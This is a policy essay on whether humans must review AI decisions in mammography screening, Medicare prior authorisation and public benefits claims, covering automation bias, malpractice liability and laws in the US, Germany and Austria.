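Every woman in MASAI had at least one radiologist read her mammogram, so the trial did not test using AI without a radiologist. It supports dropping the second reader for most women, and a legislator could cite it against a law that requires two readers. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, draws a similarly limited conclusion, that the results might justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work.

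An earlier Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing the software alone. Two radiologists and a program separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out that the program alone would have led to 246 cancer diagnoses, two radiologists to 250, and the program with one radiologist to 261.

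One radiologist added 15 cancers to those the program found. That is a better result for the human than the written cases suggest, possibly because the radiologist read each picture without seeing the program's answer. It is also easier to add something when either reader can send a case for discussion, because an extra reader can then only increase the number of cancers found, though with more discussions and possibly more false alarms. People still decided which women to call back, even in the calculation for the program alone.

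*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany. The software labelled some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also disagreed with the "normal" label in some cases and found 20 cancers that way. They could see the label, which may have discouraged them from looking harder. The study was also not a randomised trial, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Even so, a programme that stopped having people read mammograms labelled normal would miss some cancers like these 20.

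### How review goes wrong

The best-known reason a reviewer fails is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

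Training does not seem to stop doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases, while the other received sound advice. The doctors were free to ignore it. Those given the flawed advice scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. No hospital would knowingly use software that was wrong half the time, so the experiment exaggerates how often reviewers would face an error. It may also understate how hard an error is to catch, since a doctor who has approved a thousand correct results in a row has less reason to study the next one.

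Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule software that is right. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment tended towards this mistake, giving CheXpert too little weight. It is hard to fix both mistakes at once, because telling doctors to be more sceptical should reduce automation bias but will also produce more wrong overrides. A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Doctors' opinions should be more independent if they record them before seeing the software's. But in Everett's trial, clinicians who did this scored no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. In a screening service, recording an opinion first also requires a person to read every image in full.

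A third difficulty is that doctors who work with AI may, over time, lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors still did some examinations without the software, so the researchers could compare unaided work before and after it arrived. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among 648 patients examined without the software.

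Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points within months is worrying. But the researchers did not assign the software at random, so the study does not measure how fast skill fades. Doctors may have used the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, or they may have been busier in the second period.

If the effect is real, it weakens the case for a permanent sign-off requirement, because reviewers would gradually get worse at the job the law requires them to do. A clinic could guard against this by regularly giving each doctor some cases to diagnose without AI. The results would also show whether the doctor's unaided accuracy was falling.

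### The legal risk of disagreeing

In the United States, malpractice law may discourage a doctor from overruling the software even when she sees that it is wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked people to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the cancer case. When the AI had missed the condition too, the figures in Bernstein's paper were lower, at 50.0 and 63.5 per cent.

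Suppose a radiologist believes that a shadow flagged by the software is harmless. If she clears the patient and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the software flagged the cancer and she dismissed it. If she orders another scan and it finds nothing, the patient has lost a morning and worried needlessly, but few people sue over that. She is therefore legally safer agreeing with the flag, even when she is fairly confident that it is wrong. If she agrees with a mistaken all-clear, she can cite the software's error in her defence. Dismissing false alarms is among the most useful things a reviewer can do, but these results show that it is the form of disagreement that exposes her to greater liability if she is wrong. Bernstein expects more "defensive medicine", with extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

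The experiment's participants read a short description and did not sit through a trial or deliberate, and in every version the radiologist had missed something. They never judged a doctor whose disagreement with the AI had saved a patient from an operation, but real juries would not either, because such a case would not reach court. Doctors may also respond to the risk less strongly than this reasoning suggests.

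In the brain bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent when they were told how many of the software's alarms were false. Telling jurors how often the software makes mistakes led to a smaller fall in the cancer case, which could be due to chance. Bernstein's team has also found that doctors could reduce their risk of losing a lawsuit by double-checking the AI's results, though Bettelheim points out that they may not have the time.

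Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law puts less pressure on doctors to defer to AI. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Berz argues that a doctor does not breach her duty just by declining to follow software that is more accurate on average. In Berz's view, the doctor would have a duty to use or rely on the software only if an institution had endorsed it and she had enough information to understand its limits and interpret its output.

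Berz notes that Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require diagnosis by machine once machines were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. The two views are closer than they look. English courts already treat guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as strong evidence of good practice, and expect a doctor who departs from it to explain why. If the institute recommended a program for reading scans, a doctor who overruled it would probably have to explain herself too. Until then, her judgement that a shadow flagged by the program is harmless needs only a sound medical basis.

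In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for errors caused by products they require doctors to use (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). An earlier brief from the association gave doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

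There is a case for moving some of the blame away from doctors. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently held doctors more liable than the companies that made the software or the hospitals that bought it. But a statute that protected doctors from liability when they used a product "as intended" could increase the pressure to agree with the software. A doctor who accepted a wrong result could say she had used the software as its maker intended, while one who rejected a correct result might have no such protection unless the statute also covered doctors who examined the case, disagreed and wrote down their reasons.

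## Refusing payment for medical care

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that a doctor must ask them to approve a procedure, test or drug before the patient gets it. In a survey released in 2025, 84 per cent of commercial insurers used AI tools, according to a KFF Health News story republished by Local News Matters (2026). The insurers have consistently said that they do not use AI to refuse prior authorisation requests.

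### From request to refusal

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, gets a spinal injection every three months for back pain. Medicare used to pay without requiring his clinic to get approval first. Since January 2026, the clinic has had to send his records to a private company, whose software compares them with Medicare's written conditions for covering the injection. If the records meet the conditions, the software can approve the request immediately. If the software can't determine whether they do, a nurse or doctor at the company reviews them and decides. After a refusal, the clinic can add documents and try again, while the patient waits, pays for the injection himself or goes without it. Curry learned of the new requirement only after driving two and a half hours to his appointment, and had to make the trip again.

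A Medicare refusal is both a medical decision and a benefits decision. Whether the injection is medically necessary for a man in Curry's condition is a question for a clinician. Because Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary, the answer also determines what the state owes him. As a patient, he needs a reviewer who understands back conditions, but he is also a claimant who needs a specific reason, a prompt answer and a way to challenge the decision. Most of the rules on AI in prior authorisation deal with the reviewer's expertise.

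### Who must sign a refusal

More than half of Medicare patients belong to Medicare Advantage, which covers them through private insurers. When one of these insurers expects to refuse all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, a federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.566, says the decision "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" before the insurer issues it (PocketLaw's *Section 422.566 Organization determinations*). The reviewer needs relevant expertise, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria and a current, unrestricted licence (FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations*). The regulation does not require this review for approvals, so software may grant a request by itself.

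A companion rule requires the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they would break this rule if they used an algorithm that relied on data about other patients instead of these details.

California went further in SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, after "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Taken literally, the requirement that a clinician determine medical necessity applies to approvals too.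 But the ban on software lists only denials, delays and changes, which leaves insurers room to automate approvals.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a refusal before it becomes final. The director must use "independent medical judgement" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source" (quoted in Cristante, 2026, *Can AI Replace Doctors?*). Texas and Nebraska have similar laws, but Texas bars an automated system from making a refusal even partly, whereas Nebraska only stops an algorithm from being the sole basis for one. A Nebraska insurer could therefore argue that a clinician's quick look is enough.

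All these laws require at least a sign-off. The California and Arizona wording comes closer to requiring a human decision, because the reviewer has to think about the case rather than merely approve the software's conclusion.

### Where federal law overrides the states

A woman in Phoenix who needs a spinal injection may or may not benefit from Arizona's law, depending on who insures her.

| Her insurance | Who must take part in a refusal on medical grounds |
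|---|---|
| A policy from an insurer that Arizona regulates | The insurer's medical director, before the refusal is final |
| An employer's self-funded plan | A suitably trained health professional, whom the plan must consult if she appeals |
| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other appropriate professional, before the refusal |
| Traditional Medicare, if the injection is in the new pilot | A clinician working for the reviewing company, before the refusal |

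Most Americans with insurance through work belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself. A 1974 federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, largely exempts those plans from state insurance law. Medicare law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, but not those on licensing and solvency. Traditional Medicare is a federal programme, so she probably could not use HB 2175 against a company reviewing her request on Medicare's behalf.

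These limits are much older than the current dispute over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot by itself cancel SB 1120 or HB 2175. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Even a broad federal statute on AI might leave them in force, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects state insurance laws from federal statutes that do not specifically concern insurance.

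### Medicare's pilot in six states

The pilot that affected Curry is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. CMS launched it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it for six years. It covers 13 services, including spinal injections, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee procedures and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. CMS postponed two more, which may be why some accounts list 15. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

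CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, and it had reason to worry about skin substitutes. Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. But KFF attributes most of that growth to higher prices, which prior authorisation does not affect and which CMS has separately cut. Most patients who encounter the pilot will be seeking other treatment, usually for pain.

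A doctor can ask the reviewing company for approval, send the request through Medicare's regular contractor, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes these options and what happens after a refusal. If the doctor treats the patient despite a refusal, Medicare's contractor rejects the claim, and that rejection can be appealed. But a doctor normally submits a claim after treating the patient, so a patient who cannot risk the bill may never have a rejected claim to appeal. She has to rely on her doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

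Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the "averted expenses", meaning what it saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They earn nothing from a refusal overturned on appeal, and low quality scores reduce their pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the digital rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS. A company can therefore profit from a mistaken refusal if the patient and her doctor give up.

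The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. Refusal rates at the insurers in a separate KFF analysis ranged from 2 to 25 per cent in 2025 (Hughes (2026), *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, told reporters that he expected some difference from Medicare Advantage at the outset, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That is plausible, since doctors were still learning which documents to send and CMS had picked services it thought doctors overused. A high refusal rate could mean that the pilot is stopping waste or blocking needed care. To find out which, CMS would need independent clinicians to reassess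 a sample of the refusals.

The delays are harder to defend. CMS expects an answer within three days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Cantwell, a Democratic senator who wants to end the pilot, reports an average wait of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about "denial patterns".

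Much of the trouble seems to have come from a rushed launch. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona company, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson also points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But when a broken portal delays an injection, the patient stays in pain just as she would if a bad algorithm had caused the delay.

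Congress could still stop the pilot. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would end the pilot's funding.

### Refused by AI or by a clinician

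In August 2026, BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* described Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a narrowed spinal canal. Medicare refused three times to pay for a spinal injection, although his doctors sent more documents after the first refusal. After the third, he learned that AI had been involved. "It's not even another person at the other end?" he recalled thinking. He eventually offered to pay for the injection himself, which might cost $600.

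According to the official account, this should not have happened. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that his company's AI "can only be used to say yes". His assurance applies to Curry's state, but Virtix reviews requests in Magnuson's. Virtix did not answer the magazine's questions, but has said that it may refuse a request for missing documents, and that doctors can resubmit or discuss the refusal with one of its doctors.

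Both accounts could be true. Software may not have found the required information in Magnuson's records, and a clinician may then have agreed with the result. To him that would feel like a refusal by AI, while CMS could correctly report that a clinician had made the decision. Whether he got a real review depends on what the clinician read and whether she could have reached a different answer, and neither can be determined from a signature.

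Some refusals suggest that nobody read the patient's records closely. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the spinal procedure because of numbness, according to Local News Matters. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. The doctors suspected that AI had garbled the records. Friese said he had not heard of any such errors, and a hurried person could make the same mistakes. But a clinician who compared the refusal with the file should have caught either mistake.

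Friese has also said that Humata gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data support approval. The figure covers only those cases, not all requests. By that figure, about one in eight patients who qualify still has to wait for a human.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of doctors signing refusals without reviewing the claims comes from the insurer Cigna, and it may not have involved AI. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx that compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's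 doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken them 25,000 hours. Cigna could hardly have run the system at that scale if its doctors had read the records.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, since Cigna was refusing to pay bills rather than refusing prior authorisation, but patients could still be left owing hundreds of dollars. A rule that covered only AI, or only requests made before treatment, would not have applied to any of these refusals.

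Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including an argument that their plans had promised a decision by a medical director. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

California already required a doctor or other competent professional to make medical refusals when Cigna was using PxDx, but this did not prevent the practice. The newer laws give patients more grounds to challenge a refusal. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, which a doctor who has not opened the file cannot have done. HB 2175 requires independent judgement, and that doctor has little to base it on. The patient would still need evidence, because the refusal letter would look the same whether the doctor reviewed the file carefully or signed off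 with a click. The most useful evidence against Cigna was its own record of how long the reviews took. Regulators could require insurers to keep such records, and could inspect them without waiting for a leak.

Some claims need only a second of review. If a policy plainly excludes a test, no medical judgement is involved, so a rule-based system can refuse payment. The insurer should give the exclusion as its reason, so that the patient can check it against her policy, and should not present the refusal as a doctor's opinion that she did not need the test.

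### Limiting the duty to refusals

Requiring a human only for refusals makes more sense here than in eye screening, where the dangerous mistake is a wrong all-clear. If software wrongly approves an injection, the patient gets a treatment that a doctor who examined her has already recommended. She may undergo a procedure she did not need, and the public may pay for it. Auditors can check approved requests for such mistakes without making every patient wait.

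But the limit works only if it also covers delays. When approvals take seconds and refusals need a clinician, a company can comply by leaving difficult cases in a queue. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, waited more than seven weeks for his injection and cancelled an anniversary cruise, according to Cantwell. Having a clinician sign the refusal would not have shortened his wait. SB 1120 forbids software to delay care, but an insurer could argue that a shortage of reviewers caused the delay, not the software.

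A better rule would treat a request as approved if nobody decided it by the deadline. Medicare has already tried something similar by accident. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Automatic approval is a reasonable default for a $600 injection, but it would be riskier for skin substitutes, where the average bill in 2024 was about $21,200 and fraud is a concern. For those, CMS might instead fine the company for each late decision.

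Appeals are a poor substitute for a proper first review because so few patients use them. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about one refusal in nine, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than four-fifths of the refusals that were appealed. This suggests that many patients who would have won never appealed. It does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were mistakes, because people probably appeal the ones that look most wrong.

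How the company is paid also matters. Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), the policy of a Californian medical group, requires a licensed professional to review every medical refusal and forbids paying reviewers for issuing refusals. WISeR also requires the review but gives the reviewer's employer a share of the savings. Even if its clinicians are conscientious, their employer earns more when refusals stand, and it decides how many clinicians to hire and how many cases each must finish in a day. CMS could remove that incentive by paying a fixed fee for each decision, whether approval or refusal, and deducting money for late answers and for refusals that an independent clinician finds wrong.

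## Who may lawfully decide a benefits claim

The rules on denying patients medical treatment mostly concern the reviewer's medical knowledge. Benefits claims seldom involve a licensed profession. When a tax authority stops a mother's Child Benefit, for example, the legal question is whether the state may use its power over her without an official taking part. Countries have answered this question very differently.

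| Benefit or law | May software decide alone? | How the claimant gets an official |
|---|---|---|
| Food aid, United States | No | A public employee must interview her and decide |
| Disability benefits, United States | No | An examiner decides, normally after a doctor or psychologist has reviewed the medical evidence |
| Social benefits, Germany | Yes, unless something about the case calls for an official | She supplies facts that the automatic process would miss, or objects afterwards |
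| General procedure code, Austria (passed in autumn 2026) | Yes, in areas that a regulation names | She objects within two weeks |
| Benefits, New Zealand | Yes, for almost any decision | She asks for a review |
| Benefits, Britain | Yes in law, though the department has promised that staff will decide | She relies on the department's policy |

### Public employees and doctors in the United States

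Under federal rules, the states decide who gets SNAP, the main American food aid programme. Only public employees hired through a merit system, meaning for their qualifications rather than their political connections, may interview applicants and decide whether they qualify. Volunteers and contractors can help with the form.

Congress first required merit hiring in state welfare programmes in 1939, to stop politicians from rewarding their supporters with jobs. Software cannot be hired on merit, so a state that let a computer program decide food aid claims would break the rule. The program may still calculate an applicant's income and propose an amount. An employee who accepts whatever it proposes probably complies, so in a busy office the employee may do little more than sign off.

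Indiana's experience shows another weakness in regulating only who decides a claim. An official will make mistakes, however she was hired, if nobody competent gathers the evidence and her file is incomplete. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise applications for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance. Contractors answered telephones and scanned documents, while state employees kept the final decision. Claimants complained that their papers went missing and that the state then refused them benefits for failing to cooperate. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009.

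Medicaid has a looser version of the merit rule. A state may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency that hires on merit, but in many states the agency's computer system approves simple applications automatically. Federal rules also require the state to try to renew people's coverage using data it already has before asking them for anything. The merit rule therefore limits which agency may decide but doesn't guarantee that anyone there reviews a particular case.

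Social Security disability claims usually depend on medical evidence. A 2015 statute requires the agency to make "every reasonable effort" to have a physician review that evidence before the first decision, or a psychiatrist or psychologist if the claimant has a mental impairment. The statute ended the practice in about 20 states of letting an examiner without medical training decide many claims alone. The agency uses a predictive model to pick out strong claims for faster handling. This seems a good use of software, since a mistake by the model can make a claimant wait longer but doesn't deny her the benefit.

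### A hearing before payments stop

The United States Constitution adds a protection when the state moves to end a benefit. In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after officials had considered a caseworker's recommendation and any written reply. The family could argue its case in person only at a later hearing, and would be repaid if it won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that this hearing came too late, because stopping payments first could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live" while she waited.

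Before stopping benefit payments, the state must tell the recipient why, let her speak and let her question the witnesses against her. Whoever decides must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. The justices did not consider whether a machine could make the decision. They wanted recipients to be able to speak because many could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper. A website that accepts only forms and uploads would put the same people at a disadvantage.

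In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused to extend this right to disability payments. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of mistakes, and what the hearing would cost the state. People did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, and the Court thought doctors' reports were more reliable than the personal testimony that often decided welfare cases. Child Benefit also goes to families who are not poor, so under American law the mother might lose on the first point. Her argument on the second would be stronger, since a flight booking is weak evidence and a short conversation would have exposed the mistake.

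People on food aid or Medicaid can rely on federal rules, rather than the Constitution, to keep their benefits during an appeal. If they ask for a hearing in time, normally before the change takes effect, their benefits generally continue until the hearing is over, although they may have to repay them if they lose. This helps a claimant more than most forms of review on request, because her household keeps its benefits while she waits.

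### Meaningful review in New York

New York tried to write a requirement specifically for software in a 2024 act, which added section 402 to its State Technology Law with an effective date of 21 December 2025. Under the 2024 text, *Use of automated decision-making systems by agencies*, no state agency may use an automated system in delivering public assistance unless the system is "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". Agencies also may not buy a system without such review.

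The weakness, as with the EU's AI Act, is that people must review the system but not necessarily each decision. If software stopped a claimant's payment, the agency could say that trained staff were monitoring the software.

The section's employment clause might have protected her better. It forbids agencies to use a system in a way that transfers state employees' existing duties to that system. Read literally, the clause would stop an agency whose officials decide claims today from handing those decisions to software, however accurate the software or careful the human review. But the clause is meant to protect jobs, so a union would be more likely to enforce it than a claimant.

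The legislature passed a follow-up act in early 2025, S 822, which covers software for hiring decisions and an inventory of the state's AI systems. A claimant's lawyer would need to check the current text of section 402 before relying on the 2024 wording.

### Germany's test of discretion

Germany has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions since 2017. Section 35a of its administrative procedure act sets two conditions, which Cornelißen explains in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). A legal provision must permit automation for that kind of decision, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". An authority has a margin of judgement when it applies a vague legal standard, such as whether a person is suitable for a post, and the courts largely leave the assessment to it.

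HMRC had discretion over whether to stop Child Benefit while it made enquiries, so under this test an official would have had to make that choice. That fits the argument that a person should decide what follows from the facts. But section 35a would not have prevented the mistake about the mother's flight, because whether she lived in the country was a question of fact, which software may decide under this test.

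The *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) amended Germany's procedure act in July 2026 but did not change section 35a. Most benefits claims come under a separate statute, Book X of the social code. Under section 31a of that book, software may decide a claim as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority does not need a further legal provision for each benefit. The section does not mention discretion, though discretion will often be a good reason to involve an official. The authority must also consider any relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would not have found.

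The test in the social code is better for the mother. Her stay in hospital is the sort of fact that software comparing travel records would miss. But somebody has to notice it, and a claimant who can only tick boxes has no way of mentioning it. German tax law, which uses a similar test, addresses this with a field on the tax return for anything the taxpayer thinks the standard questions leave out. Writing in that field is a reason for an official to handle the return. A benefits form could easily have the same field. Some claimants would use it just to get a human, but catching the cases that the standard questions miss is worth reading a few unnecessary paragraphs.

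### Austria lets the claimant cancel the machine's decision

Austrian law has required a person to approve every written administrative decision, including those that computers produce in bulk. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to relax this requirement. The three governing parties supported the change, and the right-wing FPÖ and the Greens opposed it. The upper house approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a press release from the parliament. The law takes effect at the end of the day on which the official gazette publishes it.

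The Austrian government's bill, the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, adds section 18a to the AVG, the general code of administrative procedure. The section deals with decisions that no person approves. The Vienna digital rights group epicenter.works points out that the code covers matters from social assistance to building permits, except where a field has its own procedural rules.

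The highest authority in each field, not Parliament, chooses by regulation the areas in which software may decide cases. If it has not done so, the office that handles the cases may issue its own regulation. An area must be suitable, given the facts and legal questions its cases raise and the state of the technology. If decisions depend on health data, the GDPR's stricter conditions apply. The authority must list the automated areas on its website, and software may decide only cases that begin after the area is listed.

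According to the official explanatory notes, the Nationalrat's *Erläuterungen*, routine mass procedures are the obvious candidates for automation because the law largely fixes the result. Unlike Germany, Austria does not exclude discretionary decisions. The notes suggest that software could exercise discretion if the authority had settled in advance how to treat different kinds of case. Under that approach, software alone could have applied HMRC's policy of stopping payments first, and there would have been no official to make an exception for a mother in hospital until she objected.

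#### Whose decision it is

If nobody approves an individual decision, something else must make it the authority's decision. In a 1987 case about computer-generated decisions, Austria's Constitutional Court held that the authority must have a "determining influence" on the automated process. It also held that a decision needs neither a signature nor an act of will by any particular person.

Section 18a requires the authority, at a minimum, to understand sufficiently how the system works, run and document a trial before using it, be able to intervene, and keep checking the results. According to the notes, approval of the program by the head of the office can be enough for a rule-based system, since the rules determine every result in advance. For a learned model, the authority must also be able to trace the training data and know enough to predict the model's results on good grounds. The model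 should generally not keep changing itself after approval, and adapting it to a new law requires another approval and trial. Officials then check a sample of its decisions.

According to epicenter.works, these are standard measures for managing any computer system and do not show whether the authority has a determining influence. The objection is strongest for language models. A successful trial gives an authority reason to trust a model, but it does not mean the authority determines the model's decisions. The 1987 ruling concerned programs in which people had written every step, and it is hard to know how the court would apply it to a system that nobody can fully explain.

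#### Two weeks to object

Each automated decision must be labelled as fully automated and include instructions for objecting. The explanatory notes also describe a plain-language summary, but the bill does not require one.

The claimant then has two weeks to object in writing, and the process is about as easy as review on request could be. She must identify the decision and make clear that she wants it cancelled, but she does not have to give reasons. Her objection cancels the decision immediately, even if it was correct, and the authority cannot prevent this. A person must then make a new decision, which she can challenge in the administrative court.

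How much cancelling the first decision helps her depends on what that decision did. If software had stopped her social assistance, cancellation should restore her payments, which the GDPR would not do. If it had refused a new claim, the claim would be undecided and she would still have no money. If it had awarded her €600 a month when she expected €900, her objection would apparently cancel the €600 too. The bill sets no special deadline for the new decision, and the general code usually gives an authority up to six months, so a woman with rent to pay might sensibly accept less than she is entitled to. Parliament could have avoided this by letting the undisputed part of an award stand until an official decided the rest.

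Once the time for objecting to an automated decision has passed, the authority may also cancel or alter the decision, up to two months after issuing it. A person must make any replacement decision. The notes call this power an "emergency brake" for a system that may have made the same mistake in thousands of cases. The authority does not have to show that a particular decision was wrong. The new decision can leave the claimant worse off, but the authority must, as far as possible, preserve the rights she has already acquired.

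#### The arguments for and against

Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, told a parliamentary committee that only mass decisions would qualify, such as those on large numbers of similar grant applications, and not building permits for individual projects. A ministry official added that AI would never weigh evidence, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). Jochen Danninger of the Austrian Economic Chamber, quoted in WKÖ (2026), expects automation to speed up simple, standardised procedures. The same law also lets authorities grant some benefits without an application, if the benefit's statute allows it and the authority can obtain all the relevant facts automatically. Austria already pays family allowance this way.

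The main objection is that the government's promises are not in the bill. Its wording does not exclude social assistance or asylum, as epicenter.works complains, and it does not stop an authority from using a language model. Austria's roughly 2,092 municipalities could each make their own choice in local matters. In the National Council debate, reported in APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the independent member Veit Dengler argued that parliament should have separated ordinary automation from generative AI. The FPÖ called the bill vague, far too broad and possibly unconstitutional (FPÖ (2026)), but one of its members had told the committee that he could imagine a unanimous vote if the statute itself named the suitable areas. If the government intends to automate only mass decisions, it would have lost very little by writing that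 into the statute.

Critics also dislike the imbalance between the claimant's two weeks and the authority's two months. *AVG*, an annex to epicenter.works' open letter to parliament, argues that the person affected carries the risk of a system failure, when the authority that runs the system should. Comparing the two periods is a little unfair, because the claimant can cancel a decision without a reason and the authority cannot undo that. But she may not find an error within two weeks, and if she spends an award in good faith, a cut six weeks later could be serious. Parliament could have let the authority correct mistakes in her favour at any time, as other rules already do, and made cuts apply only to future payments.

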